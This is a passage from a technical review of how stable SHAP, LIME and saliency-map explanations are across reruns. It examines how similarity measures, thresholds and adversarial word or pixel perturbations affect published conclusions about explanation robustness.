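The rank change matters to Applicant 1 if the lender gives only the three main reasons for a refusal. After run A, the applicant might try to reduce debt, but after run B the reasons would include age, which nobody can change. If the lender showed all six values, the applicant would see from either run that the six factors count about equally, and the changed order would hardly matter.

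### Three measures on the same pairs of runs

Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on four tabular datasets with five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two neural networks. They set aside a fifth of each dataset as test cases and explained each test case five times with 100 background rows per run, which gives ten pairs of runs per case. They then scored every pair with L2, the Jaccard distance between the top-three sets, and rank-biased overlap (RBO), and counted how often each score exceeded a reference level. These are the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, with randomly drawn background rows:

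| Dataset | Test cases | Features | L2 above reference | Top-3 Jaccard above reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment delays, the Jaccard figure ranged from 10% to 65% across the five models and three ways of choosing background rows. The L2 figure was about 0% in every case. When background rows were chosen at random, RBO exceeded its reference in 23% to 42% of comparisons for three of the models.

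On this dataset, with the FT-Transformer and random rows, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. The "compress then explain" method, which chooses rows that better represent the training data, lowered this to 32.0%. Using 1,600 random rows instead of 100 lowered the share of pairs above the Jaccard reference from 49% to 19%.

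Hwang and colleagues suggest that ranks change while L2 distance stays small because many importances are nearly equal. Their evidence is indirect, since they report average importances and not the gaps within individual explanations. Near-ties alone also cannot explain their refused-loan example, in which the importance of existing credit lines varied from 0.004 to 0.084 over five runs and its rank varied from eleventh to second. That applicant is unusual, however, because no feature reached the top three in at least four of the five runs, whereas three features did for the median German Credit applicant.

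### How strict are the reference levels?

The reference level for L2 comes from a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total importance T among d features at random. On average, a leading group of r features (a third of all features, rounded down) shares a fraction ρ of the total equally, and the other features share the rest equally. A parameter κ controls how closely each draw follows these averages. The typical L2 distance between two draws is

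√[ 2T²/(κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)) ].

The reference levels for Jaccard and RBO come from a Mallows model, which produces random variations on a shared ranking. The probability of each variation is proportional to q^K, where q is between 0 and 1 and K is the number of feature pairs ordered differently than in the shared ranking. A smaller q keeps the variations closer to the shared ranking. Hwang and colleagues tried several settings of each model and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

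Both models compare two independent draws around a shared centre, so neither is stricter by construction. However, their thresholds differ greatly in size relative to the distances in the data. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives an L2 threshold of 0.125 (T = 0.4, κ = 15, ρ = 0.8). With random rows, the explanations were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from one based on the full training set. Two runs can therefore be at most 0.020 apart on average, less than a sixth of the threshold. Even with 25 background rows, no pair exceeded the threshold for either neural network.

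The total importance of 0.4 is an average across the datasets and may be too high for this one. Only 6.7% of its borrowers had serious payment delays, so most predictions are probably low, which would make the total smaller. The threshold is proportional to the total, so a total of 0.1 would lower it to 0.031.

The Jaccard threshold, by contrast, is about 0.3. Replacing one of three features gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in the top-three set exceeds the threshold. At q = 0.3, the Mallows model's strictest setting, 57% of pairs of rankings from the model would also exceed it.

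A fairer test applies one model to both measures. The Dirichlet model also produces rankings, so its draws can show how often the top-three set would change. The table compares these rates, calculated from the models' formulas, with the observed ones for the FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Observed | Mallows, q = 0.3 | Dirichlet, κ = 15, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 57% | 39% |
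| German Credit | 28% | 57% | At least 90% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 57% | At least 83% |
| ACS Income | 24% | 57% | At least 83% |

The Dirichlet rates differ so much because the size of the leading group depends on the number of features. With 10 features, the group has exactly three members, so the top-three set is fairly stable. With 16, the group has five members, each equally likely to take one of the three places, so the set is less stable.

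When the Dirichlet model is the only reference, there is still a contrast between L2 and top-3 Jaccard on Give Me Some Credit, but it is much weaker than 0% against 49%. There is no such contrast on the other three datasets, because the runs agree better than the model's draws on both measures. Most of the published contrast could therefore come from the thresholds. The 42.9% rate at which the leading feature changes does not depend on any reference model, so it is stronger evidence that a single SHAP run is unreliable for someone who wants to know the main reason for a prediction.

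### Stable runs with a different answer

K-means clustering can make SHAP more repeatable by summarising the training data as a fixed number of representative rows, which vary little between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset it moved the explanations away from those based on the full training set.

K-means sampling gives larger distances than random rows under both L2 and top-3 Jaccard. The average L2 distance from the full-background explanation was 0.026 to 0.051 with K-means, roughly three to eight times the distance with random rows. For the decision tree, the Jaccard distance exceeded its threshold in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random rows. The L2 threshold of 0.125 would hide this difference because both methods are well below it.

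SHAP defines a feature's contribution relative to the background data, so summarising that data with K-means changes the quantity being estimated. The resulting explanations are not necessarily wrong, but agreement between runs cannot show whether they estimate the quantity the user wants.

### Reruns as the reference level

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures changes in explanations against the variation between reruns instead of a simulated reference level. Patel explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band and explained the predictions again. With three bands of equal width, SHAP's attribution for age changed by a median of 0.0215, 59 times the change from rerunning SHAP on the original data. But the feature rankings before and after banding had a median Spearman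 correlation of 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

Here, comparing attribution sizes shows a change that comparing rankings barely detects, the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues found. The conclusion depends as much on the reference level as on the measure. For Patel's 12 features, the Dirichlet threshold would be 0.129, so a change of 0.0215 in one attribution would look negligible.

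Using the variation between reruns as the reference level also changed the conclusion about LIME. LIME's attribution for age changed under all six ways of grouping ages, but the change exceeded that variation in only two. The other four may still have had an effect, because Patel used the same random draws before and after grouping the ages, which cancels some of the noise, but different draws for the reruns.

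### Stability indices for LIME

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs, then averages the results over pairs of runs and features. Both range from 0 to 100.

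Neither index measures the order of the features directly. Two runs that select the same seven features in opposite orders have a VSI of 100. CSI can also be higher when the coefficients are estimated less precisely, because wider intervals overlap more easily. If two runs give coefficients of 0.10 and 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01, the intervals do not overlap and CSI counts the coefficients as different. With a standard error of 0.06, the intervals overlap and CSI counts the coefficients as stable. A high CSI is therefore good evidence of stability only if the intervals are narrow.

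Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on a loan applicant whom a model had classified as a good payer. The explanations were consistent under one choice of settings but conflicted under another. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable settings that still give a relevant local explanation, using R² to check how well LIME's linear model fits. Without this check, a user could choose settings that give the same poor approximation every time.

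### Attribution separability

Another approach measures how far down the ranking the order can be trusted. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run a method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. They define the distance between two distributions as one minus the ratio of the area the two share to the total area the two cover. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart.

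For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the distance is

(2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = gap/(2σ)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.67σ, at which independent attributions would swap places in about 3% of runs. The guarantee is weaker if the distributions are not normal. A bound in Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, which requires only independence, allows swaps in up to 28% of runs at the same gap.

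Separability can also show how many top features to compare. On a customer churn dataset, LIME's top six features formed a clearly separate group in about 60% of cases, but its top four did so in only about 30%. A top-four overlap score would often split a group of similarly important features and record changes that a top-six score would not.

SHAP was more stable than LIME on this measure. For a random forest, its k was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's in 0% to 36%. Conti, Daka and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a stricter test. They selected the smallest set of features that accounted for 80% of the total importance, and counted the cases in which every run selected the same set:

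| Method | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phone prices | Customer churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LIME | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

In Patel's reruns, SHAP also varied less than LIME, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.997 compared with 0.944. This result holds under several measures, but it depends on how SHAP is run. Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for every run and found frequent changes on Diabetes too. The changes there almost disappeared when they used the full training set as the background.

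High separability, like stability in general, does not make an explanation faithful. A faithful method can also score poorly if the true importances are nearly equal, as Conti, Parafita and Brando point out. The distance can be misleadingly high when two features have the same average importance but very different spreads. It exceeds 0.9 if one standard deviation is more than about 11 times the other.

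## Attacks on explanations of text classifiers

LIME's explanations vary between runs even on the same text. An attacker can look for rewordings that change them further without changing the model's prediction.

XAIFooler, an attack by Burger, Chen and Le, first sets aside stopwords and the top few words of LIME's explanation, then orders the remaining words by how much removing each one changes the prediction. For each word in turn, it tries near neighbours from a word embedding, which places words with similar uses close together, and runs LIME on each altered text. It keeps the replacement that makes the explanation least similar to the original, provided the predicted class stays the same. It may replace up to 10% of the words, or three in short texts.

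In one example, a model diagnosed peptic ulcers from a patient's description of a rash and joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place in the explanation to eleventh without changing the diagnosis.

### Success rates under nine measures

In 2024, Burger and colleagues added a threshold to this attack. The search stops and counts as a success once the similarity falls below the threshold, which they set at 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. They attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT on tweets labelled for gender bias (11 words on average) and on symptom descriptions (29 words). They used 50 texts for each combination of measure and threshold. The measure they call Spearman is the footrule. The weighted versions of the measures use each word's importance in the original explanation as its weight.

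| Measure | Tweets, 30% | Tweets, 50% | Symptoms, 30% | Symptoms, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Kendall", weighted | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Jaccard | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Footrule | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Footrule, weighted | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
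| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.08 |

At the 50% threshold, LIME's explanations of the tweets look completely vulnerable under one measure and completely safe under another. The threshold matters as much as the measure. On tweets, RBO at p = 0.5 gives more successful attacks than Jaccard at the 30% threshold, but fewer than half as many at 50%. The measure also affects which dataset looks easier to attack. At 50%, it is the symptom descriptions under Jaccard and the footrule, but the tweets under RBO at p = 0.5, although the gaps are only five to eight texts out of 50.

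An attack can succeed without changing the main reason for a prediction. In a text about headaches, seven replacements brought the similarity below 30%, but "headaches" still ranked first, with about eleven times the weight of the next word. The replacements also damaged the text, producing phrases such as "I ai strived taking".

### The measure labelled Kendall's tau

Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is useless for these attacks because LIME's own variation alone can produce near-total success. But their formula, as in the heartburn example, counts mismatched positions instead of flipped pairs. The table compares the two measures, both scored from 0 to 1, on a list of seven features, A to G.

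| Change | New order | Positions that match | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swap | B A C D E F G | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| New feature X enters at the top, G drops out | X A B C D E F | 0 | 0.75 |
| G moves to the top | G A B C D E F | 0 | 0.71 |
| Complete reversal | G F E D C B A | 0.14 | 0 |

One insertion at the top shifts every other feature down a place, so no position matches, although A to F keep their order. A complete reversal even counts as a smaller change than one insertion under the position count, because D stays in the middle. The pair score for X uses the rule of Fagin and colleagues for missing features.

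One would expect attacks to succeed almost every time when the measure counts matching positions. LIME's least important words swap places easily, and one word that moves up the list shifts every word it passes. The conclusion therefore applies to position matching and is not evidence about Kendall's tau.

The real tau might well have been open to the opposite criticism. Burger and colleagues turn a distance into a similarity by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. If the distance counted inverted pairs, two unrelated orderings of the same words would have an average similarity of 50%. To get below 30%, an attack would have to reverse more than 70% of the pairs, which is much harder than scrambling the list.

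### What RBO measures at 0.5 and at 0.9

Weighted Jaccard and RBO at p = 0.9 produced few successful attacks. Burger and colleagues attribute this to both measures effectively requiring the top few words to change. This is plausible for weighted Jaccard, since an explanation that keeps its dominant word also keeps most of its weight, but it conflicts with how RBO weights ranks. The top-ranked word accounts for 69% of the RBO score at p = 0.5 but only 26% at p = 0.9, so p = 0.9 depends least on the top of the list among the three settings. Burger and colleagues themselves note that values of p near 0 favour the top features.

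The better explanation is that RBO at p = 0.9 cannot fall very low when two short lists contain the same words. For seven words, the term that extrapolates from the final overlap carries 48% of the weight, so even a complete reversal scores 0.64, too high to count as a successful attack at any of the four thresholds. With eleven words, the minimum is 0.48. An attack can therefore hardly succeed by reordering alone and also has to remove words from the explanation.

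At p = 0.5, RBO is close to a yes-or-no test of whether the top word changed. The score is at most 0.5 if the word changed and at least 0.69 if it did not, so the 50% and 60% thresholds are equivalent. The success rates at the two thresholds are identical, at 0.40 for tweets and 0.24 for symptoms.

In 40% of tweets and 24% of symptom descriptions, the attack displaced the word that LIME had ranked first. These rates have a clearer meaning than the others in the study. When the attack succeeded, it had replaced on average 7% of the words in a tweet and 5% of those in a symptom description.

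### One measure to steer and to score

Each measure in the 2024 study both guided the attack and scored it, so a success rate depends on both how strict the measure is and how well it guides the search. Jaccard, for instance, falls whenever a new word replaces a listed one, so almost any replacement counts as progress. Scoring every finished text with all nine measures would separate the two effects. Burger and colleagues report such scores for the heartburn text, but their success rates use only the measure that guided the attack.

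Burger, Chen and Le had kept the two roles apart in 2023. They steered with RBO, which they preferred partly because it responds more gradually than the alternatives. In their simulation of 50,000 orderings of 50 features, the other measures gave a similarity of zero for over half the orderings, which would leave a search with nothing to follow. They then scored the results by three other measures: the average number of places that the top words moved, a rank correlation turned into a distance, and the share of top words that stayed at the top. For comparison, they also reran LIME on the unchanged text and ran the same search steered by L2. These are the results for DistilBERT:

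| Dataset (top words compared) | Places moved: rerun, L2, RBO | Share still at the top: rerun, L2, RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (5) | 4.92, 9.07, 10.43 | 0.83, 0.81, 0.75 |
| Symptoms (3) | 1.30, 2.98, 3.95 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Tweets (2) | 0.53, 2.06, 2.02 | 0.89, 0.66, 0.71 |

The RBO attack changed explanations more than a rerun did on all three scoring measures, across all three datasets and models, but the size of the effect depended on the measure. Averaged over all settings, the number of places moved rose by 128% compared with a rerun, while the share of words still at the top fell by about 15%. RBO usually steered the attack better than L2, but this finding is less secure. On tweets with DistilBERT, L2 did slightly better on both measures in the table, and RBO did better on rank correlation (0.48 against 0.39).

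Even the comparison with a rerun may make the attack look stronger than it is, because a search that keeps the lowest-scoring of many candidates partly selects for LIME sampling noise that happened to lower the score. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 50 equally good candidates will score about 0.11 below their average. Explaining the final text again with fresh samples would remove this bias.

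Burger, Chen and Le also measured how much LIME's explanations depend on its number of samples, comparing results from 1,000 to 7,000 samples with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for tweets, 84% for symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews. They criticise an earlier attack for using only 500 samples, which makes LIME look less stable than it is. The 2024 study cites this variation as a reason to keep thresholds below 70%. But one threshold cannot suit all nine measures, so each needs its own reference level from reruns on unchanged text.

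A low success rate can also result from a weak search. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, compared the usual greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, recombines them and mutates the best. They used 20 texts per dataset. On symptoms at the 50% threshold, the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 0.04 to 0.30 under weighted Jaccard and from 0.22 to 0.50 under RBO at p = 0.5. On tweets at 30%, its success rate was higher than the greedy search's under RBO at p = 0.5 but lower under the footrule (0.12 versus 0.20). Small differences are weak evidence with so few texts, but the rise under weighted Jaccard shows that its near-zero rates were partly due to the search.

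### Credit for synonyms

All these measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) instead give each replaced word partial credit based on its similarity to the original. Both papers report the same success rates.

An example from Burger shows how much of a score can come from the attacker's own edits. A patient wrote of feeling "really sick" and "worried" about a rash, and the attack changed these words to "real sickly" and "alarmed".

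| Rank | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The next table gives the published scores, followed by the scores that result if each replacement counts as the same word as its original.

| Measure | No credit | Synonym credit | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|
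| Jaccard | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Footrule | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| "Kendall" (positions) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The whole drop in Jaccard comes from the three words that the attacker replaced. They also account for about two thirds of the footrule distance, because each missing word adds half the length of the list. The position count stays low even if all three replacements count as matches, since most of its mismatches involve unreplaced words. By contrast, 76% of word pairs keep their order when the replacements are treated as the same words, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.52.

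These are the success rates at the 50% threshold before and after synonym credit:

| Measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.88 → 0 | 0.98 → 0.08 |
| Footrule | 0.83 → 0.02 | 0.92 → 0 |
| "Kendall" (positions) | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.07 → 0 | 0.08 → 0 |

The finding that LIME is easy to attack reverses under Jaccard and the footrule. It does not change under RBO at p = 0.5, which suggests that the attacks moved another word into first place rather than swapping the top word for a synonym.

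The formulas also affect the size of the drop. The Jaccard version adds credit for each synonym but still counts the original and its replacement as two different words in the denominator, so even perfect synonyms would score only 0.70 in the example. The footrule version divides the number of places moved by the synonym score, so a replacement that keeps its original's rank adds nothing to the distance, even if it is a poor synonym. Some of the printed RBO scores are too high for the stated method. The example scores 0.88 at p = 0.5, but because "rash" and "body" changed places at the top, full credit for the three replaced words would give only 0.48. The calculation may also have counted "rash" and "body" as similar.

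Synonym scores came from GloVe, a word embedding trained on tweets. fastText, another embedding, gave almost the same results. Averaged over the four thresholds, crediting synonyms lowered the attack's success rate on tweets under Jaccard from 0.54 to 0.01 with GloVe, but only to 0.34 with WordNet, a thesaurus that classes two words as either synonyms or not. Embeddings may give too much credit here, because the attack picks replacements that are close in an embedding. In one of Burger and Walter's examples, the greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips", which are close in the embedding but are different symptoms.

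Both papers apply the credit only after the attack ends. Repeating the attacks with the new measures would have taken more than a month of computation. Burger argues that this understates the results, since credit can only raise similarity. But an attack guided by the new measure would avoid replacements that earn credit and look for ones that reorder the other words. The near-zero rates therefore show that the old attacks mostly exploited word matching, but an attack designed for the new measure might still succeed against LIME.

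### Is a synonym a change at all?

Replacing "vomit" with "puked" gives a reader the same reason in other words, but the model may treat the two words differently. In another of Burger's examples, the attack replaced "heartburn", the top word, with "indigestion", which ranked only fifth in the new explanation. Giving credit for synonyms raises RBO at p = 0.5 only from 0.16 to 0.17 in this example. The increase should be small, because the new explanation attributes the diagnosis mainly to choking. Replacing a word can also alter the features themselves. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", the 2023 attack changed "think" to "thinking". LIME treats both occurrences as one feature, and that feature rose from fifth place to first.

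Not all replacements in these attacks are synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts them into synonyms for the sense used in the text, synonyms for a different sense, other forms of the same word, antonyms and unrelated words. Treating the old and new words as the same reason would be justified only for synonyms in the right sense, and perhaps for some other forms of the same word.

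If the replaced words are matched to their originals and the explanation still differs, either LIME is unstable or the model has changed how it reaches the prediction. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) scores its attack by the drop in correlation between attributions and concludes that explanations of text classifiers are very fragile. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of inference. They argue that keeping the same label is a weak constraint, since a two-class model with random reasoning would keep it half the time.

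To test this without any explanation method, Ju and colleagues built a model that first selects some of the words and then classifies the text using only those words. On film review sentences, it selected 20% of the words. They then replaced words in the text to change the selection, keeping the label fixed and counting synonyms as identical. With 10% of the words replaced, the old and new selections had an average F1 overlap of 0.32, and in 31.8% of sentences they had no words in common. With 20% replaced, the overlap fell to 0.18, about the same as for two random selections of that size.

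A faithful explanation of this model would have to change too. The experiment shows a worst case, because the search minimized overlap, and DistilBERT does not select words in this way. Still, attacks on LIME would be easier to interpret if they limited the change in the model's probabilities as well as its label. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models trained to resist adversarial inputs, and excluding low-confidence predictions.

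## Attacks and randomisation tests on image explanations

An attacker who rewrites a text has to change whole words, but one who alters an image can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used this to change saliency maps, which are attributions with one value per pixel, without changing the predicted label. They attacked 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For each photograph x, they searched for a change δ that maximises

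D(I(x), I(x + δ)),

where no pixel value may change by more than ε and the label must stay the same. I(x) is the map after taking absolute values and dividing by their sum, and D depends on the attack. The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the average pixel position, weighted by importance, as far as it can. A targeted attack raises the importance of a chosen region, and in a photograph of a truck it moved the focus of the map to a cloud. As a baseline, the researchers also added or subtracted ε at random at every pixel.

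The results were scored by top-1,000 overlap and Spearman correlation. The top-k and mass-centre attacks performed about equally well on both measures and changed the maps far more than random noise did. But noise alone, with ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three explanation methods. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000 by chance, so some agreement remained.

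Ghorbani and colleagues report that a third measure, the distance the map's centre of mass moves, tracked visible changes best. The mass-centre attack changed the maps most visibly, while random noise left their overall shape largely intact. The evidence that deliberate attacks alter saliency maps therefore does not depend on comparing single pixels, but the evidence that random noise alters them is much weaker without that comparison. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack on all three measures.

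Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the cause of the fragility with a simple model, S = g(w·x), whose gradient is w × g′(w·x). A small change in the image multiplies every attribution by the same factor, which can be large when there are many pixels. The L2 distance between the raw gradients can then be large too, but the ranking and the normalised map stay the same, so the example shows no fragility on the measures used in the experiments. In a network with several layers, the gradients of different pixels can change by different factors and so alter the ranking.

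### Matches within a window

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) objects that top-k overlap treats a one-pixel shift as a complete miss, although a viewer would hardly notice it. The paper proposes measures called LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), which also count near misses.

Let S be the top k pixels of the original map and T the top k of the changed map. N_w(S) contains every pixel in a square of 2w + 1 by 2w + 1 pixels around any member of S. The measures are

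overlap = |S ∩ T| / k

w-LENS-precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

w-LENS-recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k.

Precision is the share of old top pixels with a new one nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels with an old one nearby. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average each map over the same windows. The table shows their results for integrated gradients on normally trained models. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST images of clothing.

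| Dataset and window | Change to the image | Overlap | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | Top-k attack | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, w = 1 | Random noise | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | Top-k attack | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | Random noise | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
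| ImageNet, w = 3 | Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise that on the two small datasets, overlap is near 40% while precision is above 90%. On MNIST, however, recall is only 62%, so more than a third of the new top pixels are at least two pixels away from any old one. Precision can still be high because the windows around scattered new pixels are spread across the image and contain most of the old pixels.

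On ImageNet, using windows changes the conclusion about random noise but not about deliberate attacks. Noise appears to destroy two thirds of the explanation under overlap but only 15% under LENS. After either attack, at least 60% of the top pixels have no counterpart within three pixels. The measure also affects which attack looks stronger. The top-k attack does more damage under overlap and recall, but the mass-centre attack does more under precision, which agrees with the visual impression Ghorbani and colleagues describe.

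The attacks in the table were not designed to lower LENS. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to lower 1-LENS-precision directly, the attack became weaker, even by that measure. They conclude that attacking LENS may require different ideas, so the high scores on the small datasets may partly reflect weak attacks.

### What unrelated maps would score

Widening the windows cannot lower a LENS score, because each larger window contains the smaller one, so a rise from 40% to 90% is not by itself evidence that two maps are alike. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues use 1,000 pixels, each with a 7 by 7 window. If the windows do not overlap, they cover 95% of a 227 by 227 image (49,000 of 51,529 pixels). On MNIST, 100 windows of 3 by 3 can cover the whole image.

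The expected score for an unrelated map depends on how the top pixels are arranged. The next table gives the chance that a randomly placed pixel counts as a match when the other map's top pixels are scattered at random and when they form one compact group.

| Measure | Scattered | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, overlap | 13% | 13% |
| MNIST, LENS with w = 1 | 69% | 18% |
| ImageNet, overlap | 2% | 2% |
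| ImageNet, LENS with w = 3 | 61% | 3% |
| ImageNet, LENS with w = 3 and spread-out pixels | about 73% | 33% |

The last row refers to a second proposal by Kamath and colleagues. They argue that top pixels often cluster in one part of an object, which makes the explanation easier to attack. They therefore pick the highest-ranked pixel, exclude the window around it, pick the highest remaining pixel, and so on. In one photograph of a flower, using both windows and spread-out pixels raised the score after an attack from 0.14 to 0.95. However, 1,000 windows of 5 by 5 pixels contain 25,000 pixels in total, counting overlaps, while the image has only 16,384.

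On ImageNet, the recall of integrated gradients with spread-out pixels was 0.73 after the top-k attack and 0.72 after the mass-centre attack, while the overlaps were only 0.05 and 0.09. Two unrelated, scattered maps would have about the same recall, so these recalls are not good evidence of stability. Random noise left a recall of 0.87, clearly above the level expected for unrelated maps.

Chance levels also differ between explanation methods. A method that produces speckled maps can score about 60% on LENS with no real agreement, while one that produces compact maps would score close to zero. Ranking explanation methods by LENS therefore favours speckled maps unless each method's score is compared with its own chance level.

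### The survey

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps for flower photographs before and after a change. They report that 70% of answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. This is weak evidence, because participants who saw a clear difference between the maps could still be counted as agreeing that they were close. An answer counted for overlap only if it said that the original map alone explained the image well. An answer counted for LENS if it called the two maps similar, but also if it said that both explained the image well and were dissimilar, or that only the changed map explained it well.

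The 70% comes from one of three results:

| Change to the image | Answers counted for LENS | Overlap | 3-LENS-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 70% | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Top-k attack | 81% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Random noise | 94% | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The pair with a LENS score of 0.93 received the fewest favourable answers, though it should have received the most if LENS matched people's judgement of similarity. The result for random noise is more persuasive, and it fits Ghorbani and colleagues' observation that noise preserves the overall shape of a map.

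### Does robust training stabilise explanations?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors, also affects the model's explanations. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that structures in the image are much easier to recognise in the gradients of adversarially trained models. A related approach, IG-SUM-NORM, directly penalises changes in integrated gradients. Kamath and colleagues compared both approaches with normal training under the top-k attack. Each cell gives the scores for normal training, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM, in that order.

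| Dataset | Overlap | LENS-recall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.61, 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | 0.38, 0.74, 0.70 | 0.91, 0.96, 0.96 |
| Flower, w = 2 | 0.18, 0.59, 0.62 | 0.41, 0.84, 0.87 |

IG-SUM-NORM still helps on all three datasets when the measure changes, although the benefit is much smaller on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training still helps on Fashion-MNIST and Flower but no longer helps on MNIST.

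On ImageNet, the conclusion depends on both the explanation method and the measure. The tests there used a larger network, ResNet50, and only random noise. They also added two methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each neuron. GradSHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients. Each cell gives the score for normal training, then for adversarial training.

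| Explanation method | Overlap | 3-LENS-recall | 3-LENS-recall, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38, 0.17 | 0.79, 0.72 | 0.83, 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.87, 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.10, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.41 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29, 0.56 | 0.76, 0.97 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23, 0.17 | 0.65, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.19 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.86 |

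The normally trained model looks more stable for four of the six methods under overlap, but only two under LENS. The adversarially trained model overtakes it for GradSHAP and integrated gradients, though the lead for integrated gradients is only 0.02. The adversarially trained model's scores for GradSHAP are almost identical to its scores for gradient × input, so the two sets of scores may not be independent evidence.

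For the gradient and DeepLIFT, the order stays the same but the gap shrinks. With spread-out pixels, the gap for DeepLIFT falls from 0.27 to 0.05. Much of this drop occurs because scores that start from a chance level of about 0.73 have little room to differ. Rescaling the scores so that 0.73 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1 would make the gap about 0.18.

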